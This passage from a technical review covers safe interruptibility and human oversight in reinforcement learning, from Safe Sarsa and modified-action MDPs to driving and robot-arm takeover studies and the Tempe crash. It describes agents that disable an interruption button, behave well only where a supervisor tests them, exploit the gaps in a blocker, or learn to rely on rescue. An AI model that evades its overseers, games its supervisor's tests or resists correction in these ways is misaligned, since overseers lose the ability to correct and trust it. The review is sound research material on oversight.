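| Sarsa | The one the robot carried out | 0.5 on average |
| Safe Sarsa | One drawn from the robot's own policy | Close to 1 after training |

Safe Sarsa is Orseau and Armstrong's fix for Sarsa. The robot still shuts down when the person wants it to, but the learning update uses an action the robot would have chosen itself. With Q-learning, the robot correctly learns that shutting down earns no reward, and it never plans on having to shut down.

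This works only if the software records the executed action. If it recorded the proposed action, "carry the box", with a reward of 0 on every rainy trip, Q-learning would also value a trip at 0.5, and the robot would stay inside. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) had to change their software for this reason in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Their Rainbow agent, which combines Q-learning with a neural network, ignored interruptions when it learned from the executed action instead of the proposed one. The penalty tuple, by contrast, is meant to make corrections affect what the agent learns.

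### The button must sometimes fail

The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of states, bounded rewards and no irreversible mistakes. It also assumes that the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, and that the agent's random exploration fades away while the agent still takes every action in every state infinitely often.

The last condition is the reason θ has to start below 1. If the person shut the robot down on every trip, it would never carry a box and could not learn what carrying one is worth. Some presses of the button must therefore have no effect. Orseau and Armstrong prove that one sufficient schedule lets a press fail with probability 1/√n on the nth visit to a state, which is 10 percent on the hundredth visit and 1 percent on the ten-thousandth. If the person presses the button every time, about 200 of the first 10,000 presses fail. That many failures may be tolerable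 if the danger is rain, but not if it is a cliff. Multiplying the failure probability by a small constant makes failures rarer, but they still never stop entirely.

Orseau and Armstrong also address the concern that a superintelligent agent would inevitably resist shutdown. They consider an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run this agent. With small changes, it satisfies a weaker version of their definition, which only requires the agent's shortfall, averaged over time, to approach zero. Attempts to interrupt it at step t fail with probability 1/log(t + 1), which is still 7 percent after a million steps. This result doesn't contradict the proof about shutdown, because this agent aims for the reward it would earn without interruptions.

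The definition concerns only what the agent learns. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "interruptibility" more broadly, requiring that people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the controls. It recommends building those controls outside the agent's reasoning loop. That is sensible even for a safely interruptible agent, since a learning rule that removes a reason to interfere with the button still can't protect the button itself.

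### Paying for interruptions or deleting them

*Enter the Matrix* (2017) considers some simpler remedies, such as switching off learning while someone is pressing the button, or giving the agent extra reward to make up for what it loses. In the warehouse, an extra reward of 1 for each shutdown brings the value of a trip back to 1. An extra reward of 1.5 raises it to 1.25, and the robot then gains from being outside in the rain. Someone therefore has to know exactly how much reward the agent lost, which is hard in a longer task. The paper instead proposes moving the interrupted agent into a simulation, where it continues its task and keeps collecting reward.

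Deleting every interrupted attempt from the agent's memory can push the agent toward interruptions. The post *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example with two options, worth 1/2 and 1/3 if we ignore the discount. The second option sometimes leads to a state where an interruption always occurs. Deleting those attempts leaves only the better outcomes, which raises the agent's estimate of the second option from 1/3 to 2/3. The agent then chooses this worse option and gets interrupted more often.

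### Which algorithms take corrections into account?

Langlois and Everitt extend this analysis to teachers who judge the agent's whole policy, for example by testing it in a simulation before letting the agent act. In their model, the modified-action Markov decision process, the executed action can depend on the whole policy, including what it would do in other states.

An agent can respond to such a teacher in two ways that Langlois and Everitt call adversarial. It can steer toward states where the teacher intervenes less, as the robot does by staying inside. It can also adjust its current action, or its whole policy, so that the teacher has no reason to intervene now. Langlois and Everitt show that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa create neither incentive. Ordinary Sarsa creates only the first, because it accounts for future corrections but chooses the current action as if it will go through unchanged.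 Evolution strategies create both, because they try many complete policies and keep those with the highest total reward, so anything that affects the total affects which policies survive.

They tested this with a small task in which the agent chooses between a simulated job and a real one, but gets the other one 10 percent of the time. In either job, it can do the work properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Proper work earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while the exploit earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Before the real job, a supervisor runs the agent's policy in the simulation. If the policy uses the exploit there, the supervisor aborts the real job and the agent receives −3.

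| Algorithm | Job chosen | In the simulation | In the real job | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Safe Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Works properly | Exploits | 2.7 |

Each algorithm settled on the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. An agent that always worked properly in the real job would score 1.8 on average, so none of them learned what the supervisor wanted. The evolution strategy produced an agent that behaves well only where the supervisor tests it, although nobody programmed it to mislead. Langlois and Everitt say the Q-learning and Safe Sarsa agents are arguably the best of these despite their low scores, because the supervisor can see from their failures that the reward is wrong.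 This is persuasive as long as someone looks at the failures and corrects the reward.

The next action used in the update matters more than whether learning is on-policy or off-policy, which Leike and colleagues had suggested was the difference. Safe Sarsa is on-policy, yet it ignores corrections just as Q-learning does. For many other algorithms, the effect of correction remains uncertain. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether methods that search directly for a good policy could easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt ran one such method, REINFORCE, on a problem where the environment favoured whichever actions the policy made unlikely. REINFORCE behaved differently from all the other algorithms they tested, and they left the explanation to future work.

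Their convergence proofs, like Orseau and Armstrong's, require the agent to carry out every action in every state infinitely often. Random exploration doesn't guarantee this when a teacher changes the actions. If the teacher always stops the agent from moving right from square 33, the agent never carries out that move, and the proofs don't apply. Ordinary Sarsa may not even have a stable solution to converge to.

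### What ignoring corrections costs

Two gridworlds from Leike and colleagues show the drawback of an agent that ignores changes to its actions. In the first, the path to the goal passes through a square where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the attempt ends. The agent can disable the interruption by taking a detour to a button. In the second, there is a bottle of whisky on the path. Drinking it earns a small reward but makes most of the agent's later moves random.

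| Algorithm | Disables the interruption | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Safe Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

In Langlois and Everitt's tests on slightly altered versions of the two worlds, every algorithm behaved correctly in one and incorrectly in the other. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa treat both drunken stumbling and a supervisor's interruption as changes to the executed action, so they ignore both. A robot that damages its own motors poses the same problem.

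Engineers can sometimes make an agent ignore interruptions but learn to avoid self-damage by recording the executed action after an interruption and the intended action after self-damage. This works only if the change to the action depends only on the current state and the policy's choice in that state, so it can't handle a supervisor who tests the whole policy.

An agent that ignores corrections also doesn't learn what they were for. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward already describes the task correctly. Suppose instead that rain ruins the robot's electronics but the reward doesn't include the damage. A robot that ignores interruptions has no incentive to avoid the person who carries it inside, but it also doesn't learn to avoid the rain. It will go out in every storm, and someone will have to carry it in each time. If the person leaves, the robot will stay out in the rain.

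Some interruptions should affect the agent's plans. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that is shut down every night at 2 a.m. The robot shouldn't resist the shutdown, but it should put down any boxes it is carrying beforehand. They say that handling such interruptions may need a completely different solution.

Researchers who study safety filters, programs that override unsafe actions, often take the opposite approach and train the agent to account for corrections. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that a policy that doesn't account for its filter may keep attempting unsafe actions. The paper proves that an agent can train with the filter in place and still learn the best policy that respects the safety limits. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), agents trained this way learn tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides, though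 the same filter has to stay on after training.

The incentive to avoid overrides is useful when the filter is reliable, because the agent can avoid them only by staying where its actions are safe. If a person or a faulty blocker makes the corrections, the agent may find other ways to avoid them, as the Road Runner agent did when it found the fatal moves its blocker missed.

### Relying on rescue

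In the warehouse, an interruption reduces the robot's reward, so the robot has an incentive to avoid interruptions. But if the teacher takes over and does the job well, the agent can gain from being corrected. Suppose a beginner would earn a reward of 12 by driving a route alone, while an expert would earn 20. If the expert takes over whenever the car heads off the road and then finishes the route, the beginner can earn 20 by heading off the road.

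*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect in a driving simulator. The expert was a trained program that took over whenever it assigned the agent's action too low a probability. An agent trained with a limit on how often it could trigger a takeover completed 85 percent of test drives without the expert. Without the limit, takeovers became extremely frequent during training, and the agent learned to drive straight for the edge of the road and completed none of the test drives.

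Human supervisors can cause the same problem. When Li and colleagues removed the penalty for takeovers from HACO, the trained agent completed none of its test drives. *HAIM-DRL* (2024), a later driving study, reports a 2 percent success rate for an agent trained without a similar mechanism.

Peng and colleagues and Li and colleagues both used off-policy algorithms, but this evidently did not prevent the problem. The Q-learning proof doesn't cover their methods, which use neural networks and directly raise the value of the expert's actions. Li and colleagues explain that their value function describes the person and the agent driving together, so it can be high where the agent alone would crash. Rewards during training can also hide the agent's inability to drive safely alone, since it collects them while the expert is driving.

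## How good must the teacher be?

A teacher can miss a danger, as the first Road Runner blocker did. It can also act too late, as happened with the puck that had weak brakes, or stop a safe action, as overly strict masks do. The harm from these faults depends largely on how rare the danger is.

### Why rare dangers are hard to guard against

Suppose an agent proposes a million actions and 10 of them are catastrophic. That is one in 100,000, roughly the rate for the Pong agent once it had become careful. Suppose also that the teacher catches 99 percent of the catastrophic actions and wrongly stops 1 percent of the safe ones.

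| Proposals | Teacher stops | Teacher lets through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 catastrophic | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 999,990 safe | about 10,000 | about 990,000 |

The chance that at least one catastrophe gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10 percent. Over 100 million steps, the teacher would let about 10 through. Only about one in 1,000 of its interventions is justified, so if the teacher is a program that calls a person, that person answers about 1,000 false alarms for every real one. For false alarms to be as rare as real ones, the program could wrongly stop only one safe action in 100,000.

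The calculation assumes that the misses are independent, which is optimistic when the agent can learn to exploit them, as the Road Runner agent did.

When dangers are rare, it is also hard to measure how good a teacher is. If a blocker catches all of 120 new catastrophic examples, its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.01 percent would require about 30,000 catastrophic examples with no misses.

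### How wrong can the teacher's values be?

Abel and colleagues consider a teacher who knows only roughly how good each action is. Let Q\*(s,a) be the true value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and let Q_H(s,a) be the teacher's estimate. The estimates are wrong by at most β in every state and for every action. The teacher allows an action only if

$$Q_H(s,a) \ge \max_{a'} Q_H(s,a') - 2\beta$$

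This rule never removes the best action. If the best action is worth V\*, the teacher rates it at V\* − β or higher. No action is worth more than V\*, so the teacher rates none above V\* + β. The best action's estimate is therefore at most 2β below the highest estimate, so the teacher allows it.

The rule also limits how bad an allowed action can be. The highest estimate is at least V\* − β, so the teacher rates every allowed action at V\* − 3β or higher. The teacher may have overrated an allowed action by up to β, so its true value is at least V\* − 4β.

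Suppose β is 0.1 and the agent is on square 33, next to the lava.

| Move | True value | Teacher's estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.8 | 0.7 | Allow |
| Left | 0.6 | 0.6 | Allow |
| Down | 0.4 | 0.5 | Allow |
| Right, into the lava | −200 | −199.9 | Block |

The highest estimate is 0.7, so the cutoff is 0.5. Moving down just passes, although it is 0.4, or 4β, worse than moving up. A cutoff of β below the highest estimate would be stricter but could block the best move. For example, if moving left were worth 0.79 and the teacher rated it at 0.89, the cutoff would be 0.79 and the teacher would block the move up.

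The teacher always blocks any action more than 4β worse than the best one. The move into the lava is 200.8 worse, so even a teacher whose estimates were off by 50 would always block it. Such a teacher could not tell the other three moves apart. A very imprecise teacher can therefore still prevent catastrophes when they are far worse than ordinary mistakes.

But β must be at least as large as the teacher's largest error anywhere. If the teacher overlooks a single lava pit and rates the move into it at 0, β must be at least 200. The rule then allows every action rated within 400 of the highest estimate, including moves into every other lava pit. The guarantee therefore helps when a teacher misjudges how bad a danger is, but not when the teacher misses it altogether.

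Abel and colleagues state the 4β limit for the value of the agent's whole policy, but their proof covers only a single action followed by optimal behavior. An agent that loses up to 4β through its choice of action at every step can lose up to 4β/(1 − γ) in total. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this is 4. An agent that earns 0.6 per step instead of 1 loses this much, because its total is 6 instead of 10.

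The result also assumes that the agent sees the full state and that a table could list every state and action. Abel and colleagues offer the result as intuition for larger environments. In those environments, the mix of states changes as the agent learns, so a teacher who starts out accurate may not stay accurate.

A teacher who knows just one useful rule can still speed up learning. In a simulated taxi task on a 10 × 10 board, Abel and colleagues blocked the agent from dropping its passenger anywhere except at the destination. This helped a Q-learning agent, and it let another algorithm, R-MAX, effectively solve the task after a few attempts.

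### Letting the agent surpass its teacher

Many teachers step in whenever the agent acts differently from how they would. Suppose the agent is driving a car stuck behind a slow vehicle. It tries to overtake, but its cautious teacher prefers to stay behind. If the teacher overrides the agent every time, the agent never learns whether overtaking is better.

Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, have the teacher compare expected rewards instead. The teacher takes over if

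$$V^{T}(s) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{agent}}\big[Q^{T}(s,a)\big] > \varepsilon$$

V^T(s) is the reward the teacher expects if it drives from now on. Q^T(s,a) is the reward it expects if the agent takes action a and the teacher drives after that. Suppose the teacher expects a reward of 10 for staying behind a slow vehicle, and ε is 1.2. If it expects 12 after the agent pulls out to overtake, it doesn't intervene. If it expects 3 after the agent swerves off the road, the difference of 7 exceeds ε, so it takes over.

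The estimate assumes that the teacher drives afterwards, so the rule can still be too conservative. If the teacher would falter halfway through overtaking, pulling out may look like a bad idea even though the agent could have finished the manoeuvre.

Xue and colleagues prove a lower limit on the reward J that the agent and teacher earn together:

$$J_{\text{together}} \ge J_{\text{teacher}} - \frac{(1-p)\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

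Here p is a weighted version of the intervention rate. The teacher tolerates a loss of at most ε at each step the agent controls, and the discounted sum of these losses gives the lower limit on the pair's performance. There is no upper limit, so the pair can do much better than the teacher. For the rule based on disagreement, the paper proves both lower and upper limits on the pair's performance relative to the teacher's.

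The guarantee is loose in practice. With the ε of 1.2 and γ of 0.99 from the experiments, and an intervention rate of 5 percent, it allows the pair to earn up to 114 less than the teacher. Reaching the destination earned only 20, in addition to smaller rewards for speed and distance.

To account for safety, the teacher can subtract a penalty η from the reward for each violation, such as a crash. The limit on violations then rises with any reward the pair earns beyond the teacher's. If η is 10 and the pair earns 50 more than the teacher, the limit allows five additional violations. A low penalty therefore lets the agent crash more often if going faster earns enough extra reward.

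The experiments used driving programs of high, medium and low skill as teachers. Ten networks learned to estimate the teacher's values from 50,000 steps of its driving, and the teacher also took over wherever these networks disagreed too much. The agents trained on 100 simulated road scenes and were tested on 50 others, with four random seeds for each method.

With all three teachers, the agents learned to drive well within 200,000 steps and earned more reward in the tests than the imperfect teachers did. Agents trained with the disagreement rule did much worse when the teacher was mediocre or poor, and they also had more safety violations during training. The value rule needed few interventions because the researchers set its thresholds to keep the average rate below 5 percent.

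The disagreement rule did best at balancing a pendulum, where an action is a single number and the best one is usually close to the teacher's. It did poorly with a simulated hopper and walker, whose movements are more complex. The value rule needs a reward from the environment to estimate values. It also relies on those estimates being right about danger, which they may not be if they come from a poor driver's experience.

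### Learning from clumsy corrections

People who supervise robots often make poor corrections. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses the person's consistency to decide when to follow them. In one task, a robot picks up a decorative knot and hangs it on a small hook. People pick up the knot in much the same way each time, but their movements near the hook vary a lot.

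Their method, SiLRI, fits a network to the person's actions. For each state, the network gives the person's typical action h(s) and how much their actions vary. The robot's policy π then minimises

$$\frac{1}{\lambda(s)+1}\Big[-Q(s,\pi(s)) + \lambda(s)\,\lVert \pi(s)-h(s)\rVert^2\Big]$$

The first part favours actions with high estimated value, and the second favours actions close to the person's. With λ = 4, imitation gets 80 percent of the weight. The program raises λ where the robot's action is too far from the person's typical action and lowers it toward zero elsewhere. It allows a larger distance in states where the person is inconsistent, so the robot is freer to find its own solution there.

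Zhao and colleagues tested SiLRI on eight tasks with real robot arms. On the knot task, it reached a stable success rate of 100 percent after an hour. HG-DAgger, which imitates every correction, fell to 40 percent as it received more poor corrections. In another task, a skilled and an unskilled operator each supervised one training run per method. SiLRI succeeded about 74 percent of the time on average and HG-DAgger 63 percent. HG-DAgger's results also differed much more between the two operators. Two operators are too few to show how much skill matters in general.

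Consistency is an imperfect sign of quality, because a person can make the same mistake every time, and SiLRI would then follow that mistake closely. Zhao and colleagues also found that training was less efficient when operators intervened at every minor mistake, because the robot came to rely on their help. They wrote a procedure for when operators should intervene.

Other recent methods choose what to imitate in different ways. *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (2026) points out that always imitating stored actions keeps pulling the policy back toward old behavior, even after the robot has found something better. Guo and colleagues copy the path of the operator's correction but not its speed, since operators slow down for fine adjustments. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, this raised the success rate from 77.5 to 95 percent.

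Researchers often develop such methods with simulated teachers, which can mislead them about what works with people. Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated teacher that usually steps in when the robot's recent progress falls below a threshold, as their human participants tended to do. Tests with this teacher ranked six learning methods in the same order as tests with people. Results from simulated teachers that reacted to single bad actions, or at random, matched the human results less closely. The human tests involved only four participants and two tasks, so the perfect match may not hold for other people or tasks.

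### How quickly do people take over?

Tolerating a clumsy correction helps only if the person notices the problem, which gets harder as the agent improves. At the pace of the Pong overseers, a danger that occurs once in 100,000 observations turns up about once every 22 hours. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) explain that long passive monitoring can cause fatigue. If it continues, fatigue can turn into drowsiness, which dulls the senses and slows movement.

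Automated driving provides the best measurements of how long people take to step in. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 520 average takeover times, each from a different experimental condition. According to Liang and colleagues, these averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. A car at 100 km/h travels about 76 metres in that mean time.

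The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so some of the variation reflects how much time people had. Drivers took over sooner in urgent situations and when they had already taken over once in the same experiment. They took longer if they were holding a device or doing a visual task. They responded faster to requests that used sound or vibration than to purely visual requests or no request. Age had no consistent effect.

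Average takeover times don't show the slowest responses, which matter most for safety. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times are typically skewed, with some drivers taking much longer than average. Nearly all the studies in the meta-analysis used simulators, where nobody can get hurt. In a set of 1,143 takeovers from four car manufacturers, the average was only 1.14 seconds.

A car can get closer to a collision just after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 real takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with driver assistance. They measured time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the gap was still closing when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 percent of these, the shortest time to collision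 was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

For example, a car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 m/s is 4 seconds from a collision. After 1.2 seconds at that closing speed, the gap is 14 metres and the time left is 2.8 seconds. A closing gap keeps shrinking until the brakes take effect, whoever is driving, so the study doesn't show that taking over made driving more dangerous. But a teacher has to allow for the braking delay as well as their own reaction time.

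### The death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was there to watch the system and take over when necessary, which is the same job a human teacher has during training. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

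The driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It kept tracking her but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to the NTSB findings quoted by Bus & Motorcoach News. It recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, as Smart Cities Dive reported. The operator was looking down toward her phone, and Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video.

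A driver with an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds would have had almost 3 seconds left to brake or steer if warned 5.6 seconds before impact, but a warning at 1.2 seconds would have come too late. The program did not identify the danger early enough to warn the operator, so it could not make up for her inattention.

Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each test car from two to one, Fortune reported, and the unit testing the cars had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking because it was incompatible with the new system, according to Streetsblog. Uber later told the NTSB that its updated software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact.

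### Making the teacher's job easier

Shorter shifts can reduce fatigue, but they do less to prevent distraction. The NTSB found that the Tempe operator had been operating the car for only about 19 minutes. A second person in the car can help more. If each of two people misses one danger in ten, and their lapses are independent, together they miss one in a hundred. Their lapses are unlikely to be fully independent on the same dull night drive, but each person can notice when the other picks up a phone.

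Alerts spare a person from having to spot the danger themselves, but they must come early enough for the person to respond. In real-vehicle tests, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) found that two cars issued takeover requests only about half a second before leaving their lane. Even the fastest average response time in the meta-analysis, 0.69 seconds, would have been too slow.

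Studies have recommended giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds to take over, according to Liang and colleagues. They propose predicting how long each driver needs and adding a margin. In the studies they compared, the margin averaged 6 seconds, on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. If the request comes much earlier, a driver who sees nothing wrong may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Real dangers are rare, so people could easily learn to ignore a sensitive alarm.

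Slowing everything down, as in the Atari experiments, gives the person more time to react and reduces the damage if they fail. A car at half speed covers half the distance while its driver reacts and needs about a quarter of the distance to brake. However, the agent also collects experience more slowly and may learn little about driving at full speed. Some tasks, such as catching a falling object, can't be slowed down outside a simulator.

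A program can serve as a second check. If the program misses 1 percent of dangers and a person catches half of those, 0.5 percent remain. This works only if the two fail for different reasons, but darkness or an unusual obstacle can mislead both. False alarms also add up, since either the program or the person can stop a safe action.

*UniIntervene* describes a program that detects when a robot has stopped making progress and corrects it using examples from past interventions, with a person as backup. The main problem in these tasks was slow, unproductive exploration, so failing to detect a stalled robot mostly wasted time. If the same arrangement guarded against serious accidents, the person would see fewer dangers and get less practice at handling them. Staged emergencies could provide some of that practice. Drivers in the meta-analysis responded faster after an earlier takeover, although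 they may have been expecting another one.

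## How well does it work on robots and vehicles, and can supervision be withdrawn?

Robot arms can learn delicate tasks while a person stands by to correct them. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained real arms to assemble an IKEA shelf and a car dashboard, fit a timing belt, flip an object in a pan and whip a single block out of a Jenga tower. Their system, HIL-SERL, reached near-perfect success on almost all of its tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of training.

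### Robot arms

With HIL-SERL, a person first steers the robot arm through 20 to 30 demonstrations of the job. A classifier, trained on recordings to recognise success, gives a reward of 1 for a finished job and 0 otherwise. The arm then practises, and when it goes wrong, the person takes over with a SpaceMouse, a knob that can be pushed and twisted in every direction. Half the data in each learning update comes from the demonstrations and half from practice.

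The trained arms succeeded about twice as often as arms that imitated the same amount of human data, and they worked 1.8 times as fast. Luo and colleagues found that the corrections were crucial on difficult tasks. These are gains in learning, but much of the safety came from a separate controller, which lets the arm try random actions without doing damage. In tasks that involve contact, the controller makes the arm give way like a spring and limits how far each command can pull it, so even a bad action can't make the arm press very hard. The results therefore don't show whether a person could prevent accidents with a more dangerous machine.

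HIL-SERL still takes a lot of human effort. When other researchers tested it on two new sets of tasks, a person controlled the arm for 34 percent of the training steps in one study and 54 percent in the other. *UniIntervene* gives most of this work to its program for detecting stalled robots, which estimates how close the robot is to finishing, as a value V between 0 and 1, and calculates

$$R_t = (1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{7} 0.9^{\,i}\,\big(0.005-\Delta V_{t-i}\big)$$

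where ΔV is the change in V over one step. The robot should gain at least 0.005 per step, and R adds up how far it has fallen short over the last eight steps, with recent steps counting for more. If V has been stuck at 0.3 for eight steps, R is 0.02. If V has climbed to 0.3 by 0.01 per step, R is −0.02. A network predicts R, and the program takes over when the prediction is zero or higher. It then searches a memory of past recoveries for a similar situation and steers the robot toward the state that followed it.

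Its successor, *UniIntervene++*, has two automatic teachers. One steers the arm back to the path of a successful demonstration. The other follows a scripted plan for the task, using the estimated positions of the objects. A scheduler learns during training whether to use one of them or leave the robot's own policy in control, and it receives a small penalty for each call to a teacher. A person can still override everything.

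Both studies used five tasks with a real robot arm, such as inserting a tube and folding a towel, but the sets of tasks differed.

| Study | Method | Success after training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| *UniIntervene* | HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% |
| *UniIntervene* | UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |
| *UniIntervene++* | HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| *UniIntervene++* | UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
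| *UniIntervene++* | UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

The gains in success are modest. In the *UniIntervene* study, each method had 100 test attempts, and a difference of seven successes could easily be luck. In the later study, UniIntervene had no advantage over HIL-SERL. The reduction in human control is much larger. UniIntervene++ trained for 29 to 131 minutes per task, and in the longest run a person controlled the arm for only about 24 seconds.

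Under UniIntervene++, a person or a program still intervened on 56 percent of the training steps, about the same as the 54 percent on which a person intervened under HIL-SERL. The automatic teachers took over work from the operator, but someone had to prepare them in advance. When the researchers removed the scripted plan, the success rate fell to zero on both tasks they tried.

The 24 seconds of control also leave out the time a person spends watching the robot. *UniIntervene++* reports that people took over mainly early in training, when the policy could enter unsafe states, and someone has to be watching to notice that. The automatic teachers respond to poor progress rather than danger, so they would not step in if a robot hit someone's hand while moving steadily toward its goal. *UniIntervene* lists rare, unsafe and unfamiliar failures among those that still need a person.

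Results in simulation look even better. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction*, trained a simulated robot to fit window units into openings with 2 mm of clearance on each side. A tilted unit can jam, and the robot then has to pull back, turn slightly and try again. After three hours of training with 12 to 15 minutes of human control, the robot seated every window by itself. On a building site, unlike in a simulator, a jam could break the window. Jin and colleagues say that their results don't guarantee performance in the field.

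### Driving in a simulator

Most experiments with agents that learn to drive also take place in simulators, including Peng and colleagues' experiments with Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO). In EGPO, an expert program takes over when it assigns the agent's action a probability below a threshold η.

With a short list of possible actions, it is easy to see why this protects the agent. Suppose η is 10 percent, and in every state the expert acts unsafely at most 1 percent of the time. The expert can't be choosing any unsafe action as often as 10 percent of the time, so it never lets one through. The remaining risk comes from the expert's own mistakes. For the general case, Peng and colleagues prove that the total discounted risk during training is at most

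$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\left(1+\frac{1}{\eta}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}K\right)$$

where ε is the expert's chance of an unsafe action at each step, and K is the size of the largest set of actions it accepts in any state. With γ = 0.99, η = 0.5 and K = 1, the bracket equals 102. If the expert errs once in a million steps, the limit is about 1 percent. This covers the agent only while the expert is watching.

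Agents trained without a limit on takeovers learned to rely on the expert to rescue them, so EGPO sets a limit on how many steps per drive the expert controls. If the limit is 20 steps and the agent causes 50, the program increases the penalty for takeovers until the agent learns to cause fewer. The penalty depends on the current excess, the accumulated excess and how quickly the excess is changing, because a simpler rule made the penalty swing up and down.

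*From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a person as the teacher, first in a simulator and then in a real vehicle. Its method, H-DSAC, extends Proxy Value Propagation with an estimate of how uncertain each action's value is. In the simulator, the agents trained on 20 road scenes and then drove without the teacher on ten others.

| Driver | Training steps | Collisions in training | Collisions per test drive | Test drives completed |
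|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSAC, no teacher | 1,000,000 | 7,440 | 0.47 | 77% |
| IWR, imitation with takeovers | 50,000 | 49 | 4.00 | 70% |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 50,000 | 34 | 0.65 | 80% |
| H-DSAC | 50,000 | 32 | 0.31 | 83% |
| Human driver | none | none | 0.39 | 97% |

H-DSAC had about 230 times fewer collisions in training than DSAC, the same kind of learner without a human teacher. Part of this reduction comes from faster learning, since H-DSAC trained for a twentieth as many steps. It had about 12 times fewer collisions per step, which better measures how much the teacher's supervision protected the car. The teacher supplied the actions for 14,800 of H-DSAC's 50,000 training steps.

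Safe training doesn't guarantee safe driving once supervision ends. IWR had only 49 collisions in 50,000 training steps with a person ready to take over, but four per drive when it drove alone. That was more than eight times the rate of the agent that had crashed thousands of times during training.

### Driving a real vehicle

For the physical trial, Li and colleagues trained a small driverless vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University. A laser scanner measured the distances to obstacles, and a human supervisor could take over with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals. The vehicle made ten decisions per second for 100,000 steps, or about 2.8 hours of driving.

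During the first 10,000 steps, the vehicle behaved almost randomly and the person took over often. By 40,000 steps, it could drive straight, though its speed still varied, and takeovers were less common. At about 50,000 steps, the researchers introduced harder situations with pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, and the takeover rate jumped. The rate fell again by 60,000 steps, and by 80,000 the vehicle could complete the route without help.

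In tests, the vehicle stopped for a crossing pedestrian on the training route. On a second route, it steered around an obstacle, passed a stationary vehicle and got through a busy junction. These results are good evidence that a real vehicle can learn basic driving in an afternoon under supervision, but weak evidence about safety, because Li and colleagues don't report how many accidents, near misses or test drives there were. They also didn't train a vehicle without a teacher for comparison, which would have been reckless on a campus.

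### A teacher that resets the agent

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) introduces an automatic teacher called CISR. It is modelled on a parent who helps a child learn to cycle safely by adding training wheels, then running alongside, and finally letting go. The parent doesn't have to be able to ride. CISR has a fixed set of interventions, each consisting of a set of trigger states and a rule for where to put the agent when it enters one of them.

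An intervention protects the agent throughout training if it meets two conditions:

1. Every unsafe state is also a trigger state.
2. The agent can't get from a state outside the trigger set to an unsafe state in a single step.

The trigger states therefore have to form a buffer around the danger. In the lava world, the teacher could make every square next to lava a trigger. When the agent steps onto square 33, the teacher moves it back before it can continue into the lava on 43. If the agent could slide two squares in one step, the buffer would have to be two squares deep. The rescue must also work every time. Turchetta and colleagues consider this realistic for systems such as those that keep aircraft from stalling.

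The teacher limits how often the agent may need rescuing, which makes it possible to predict how the agent will do alone. An attempt with the teacher is the same as one without it until the first rescue, so the agent can fail alone only in attempts where the teacher would have rescued it or failed to save it. If a finished policy needs rescuing in 2 percent of attempts and fails despite the teacher in another 0.1 percent, it will fail in at most 2.1 percent of attempts without the teacher, as long as conditions stay the same.

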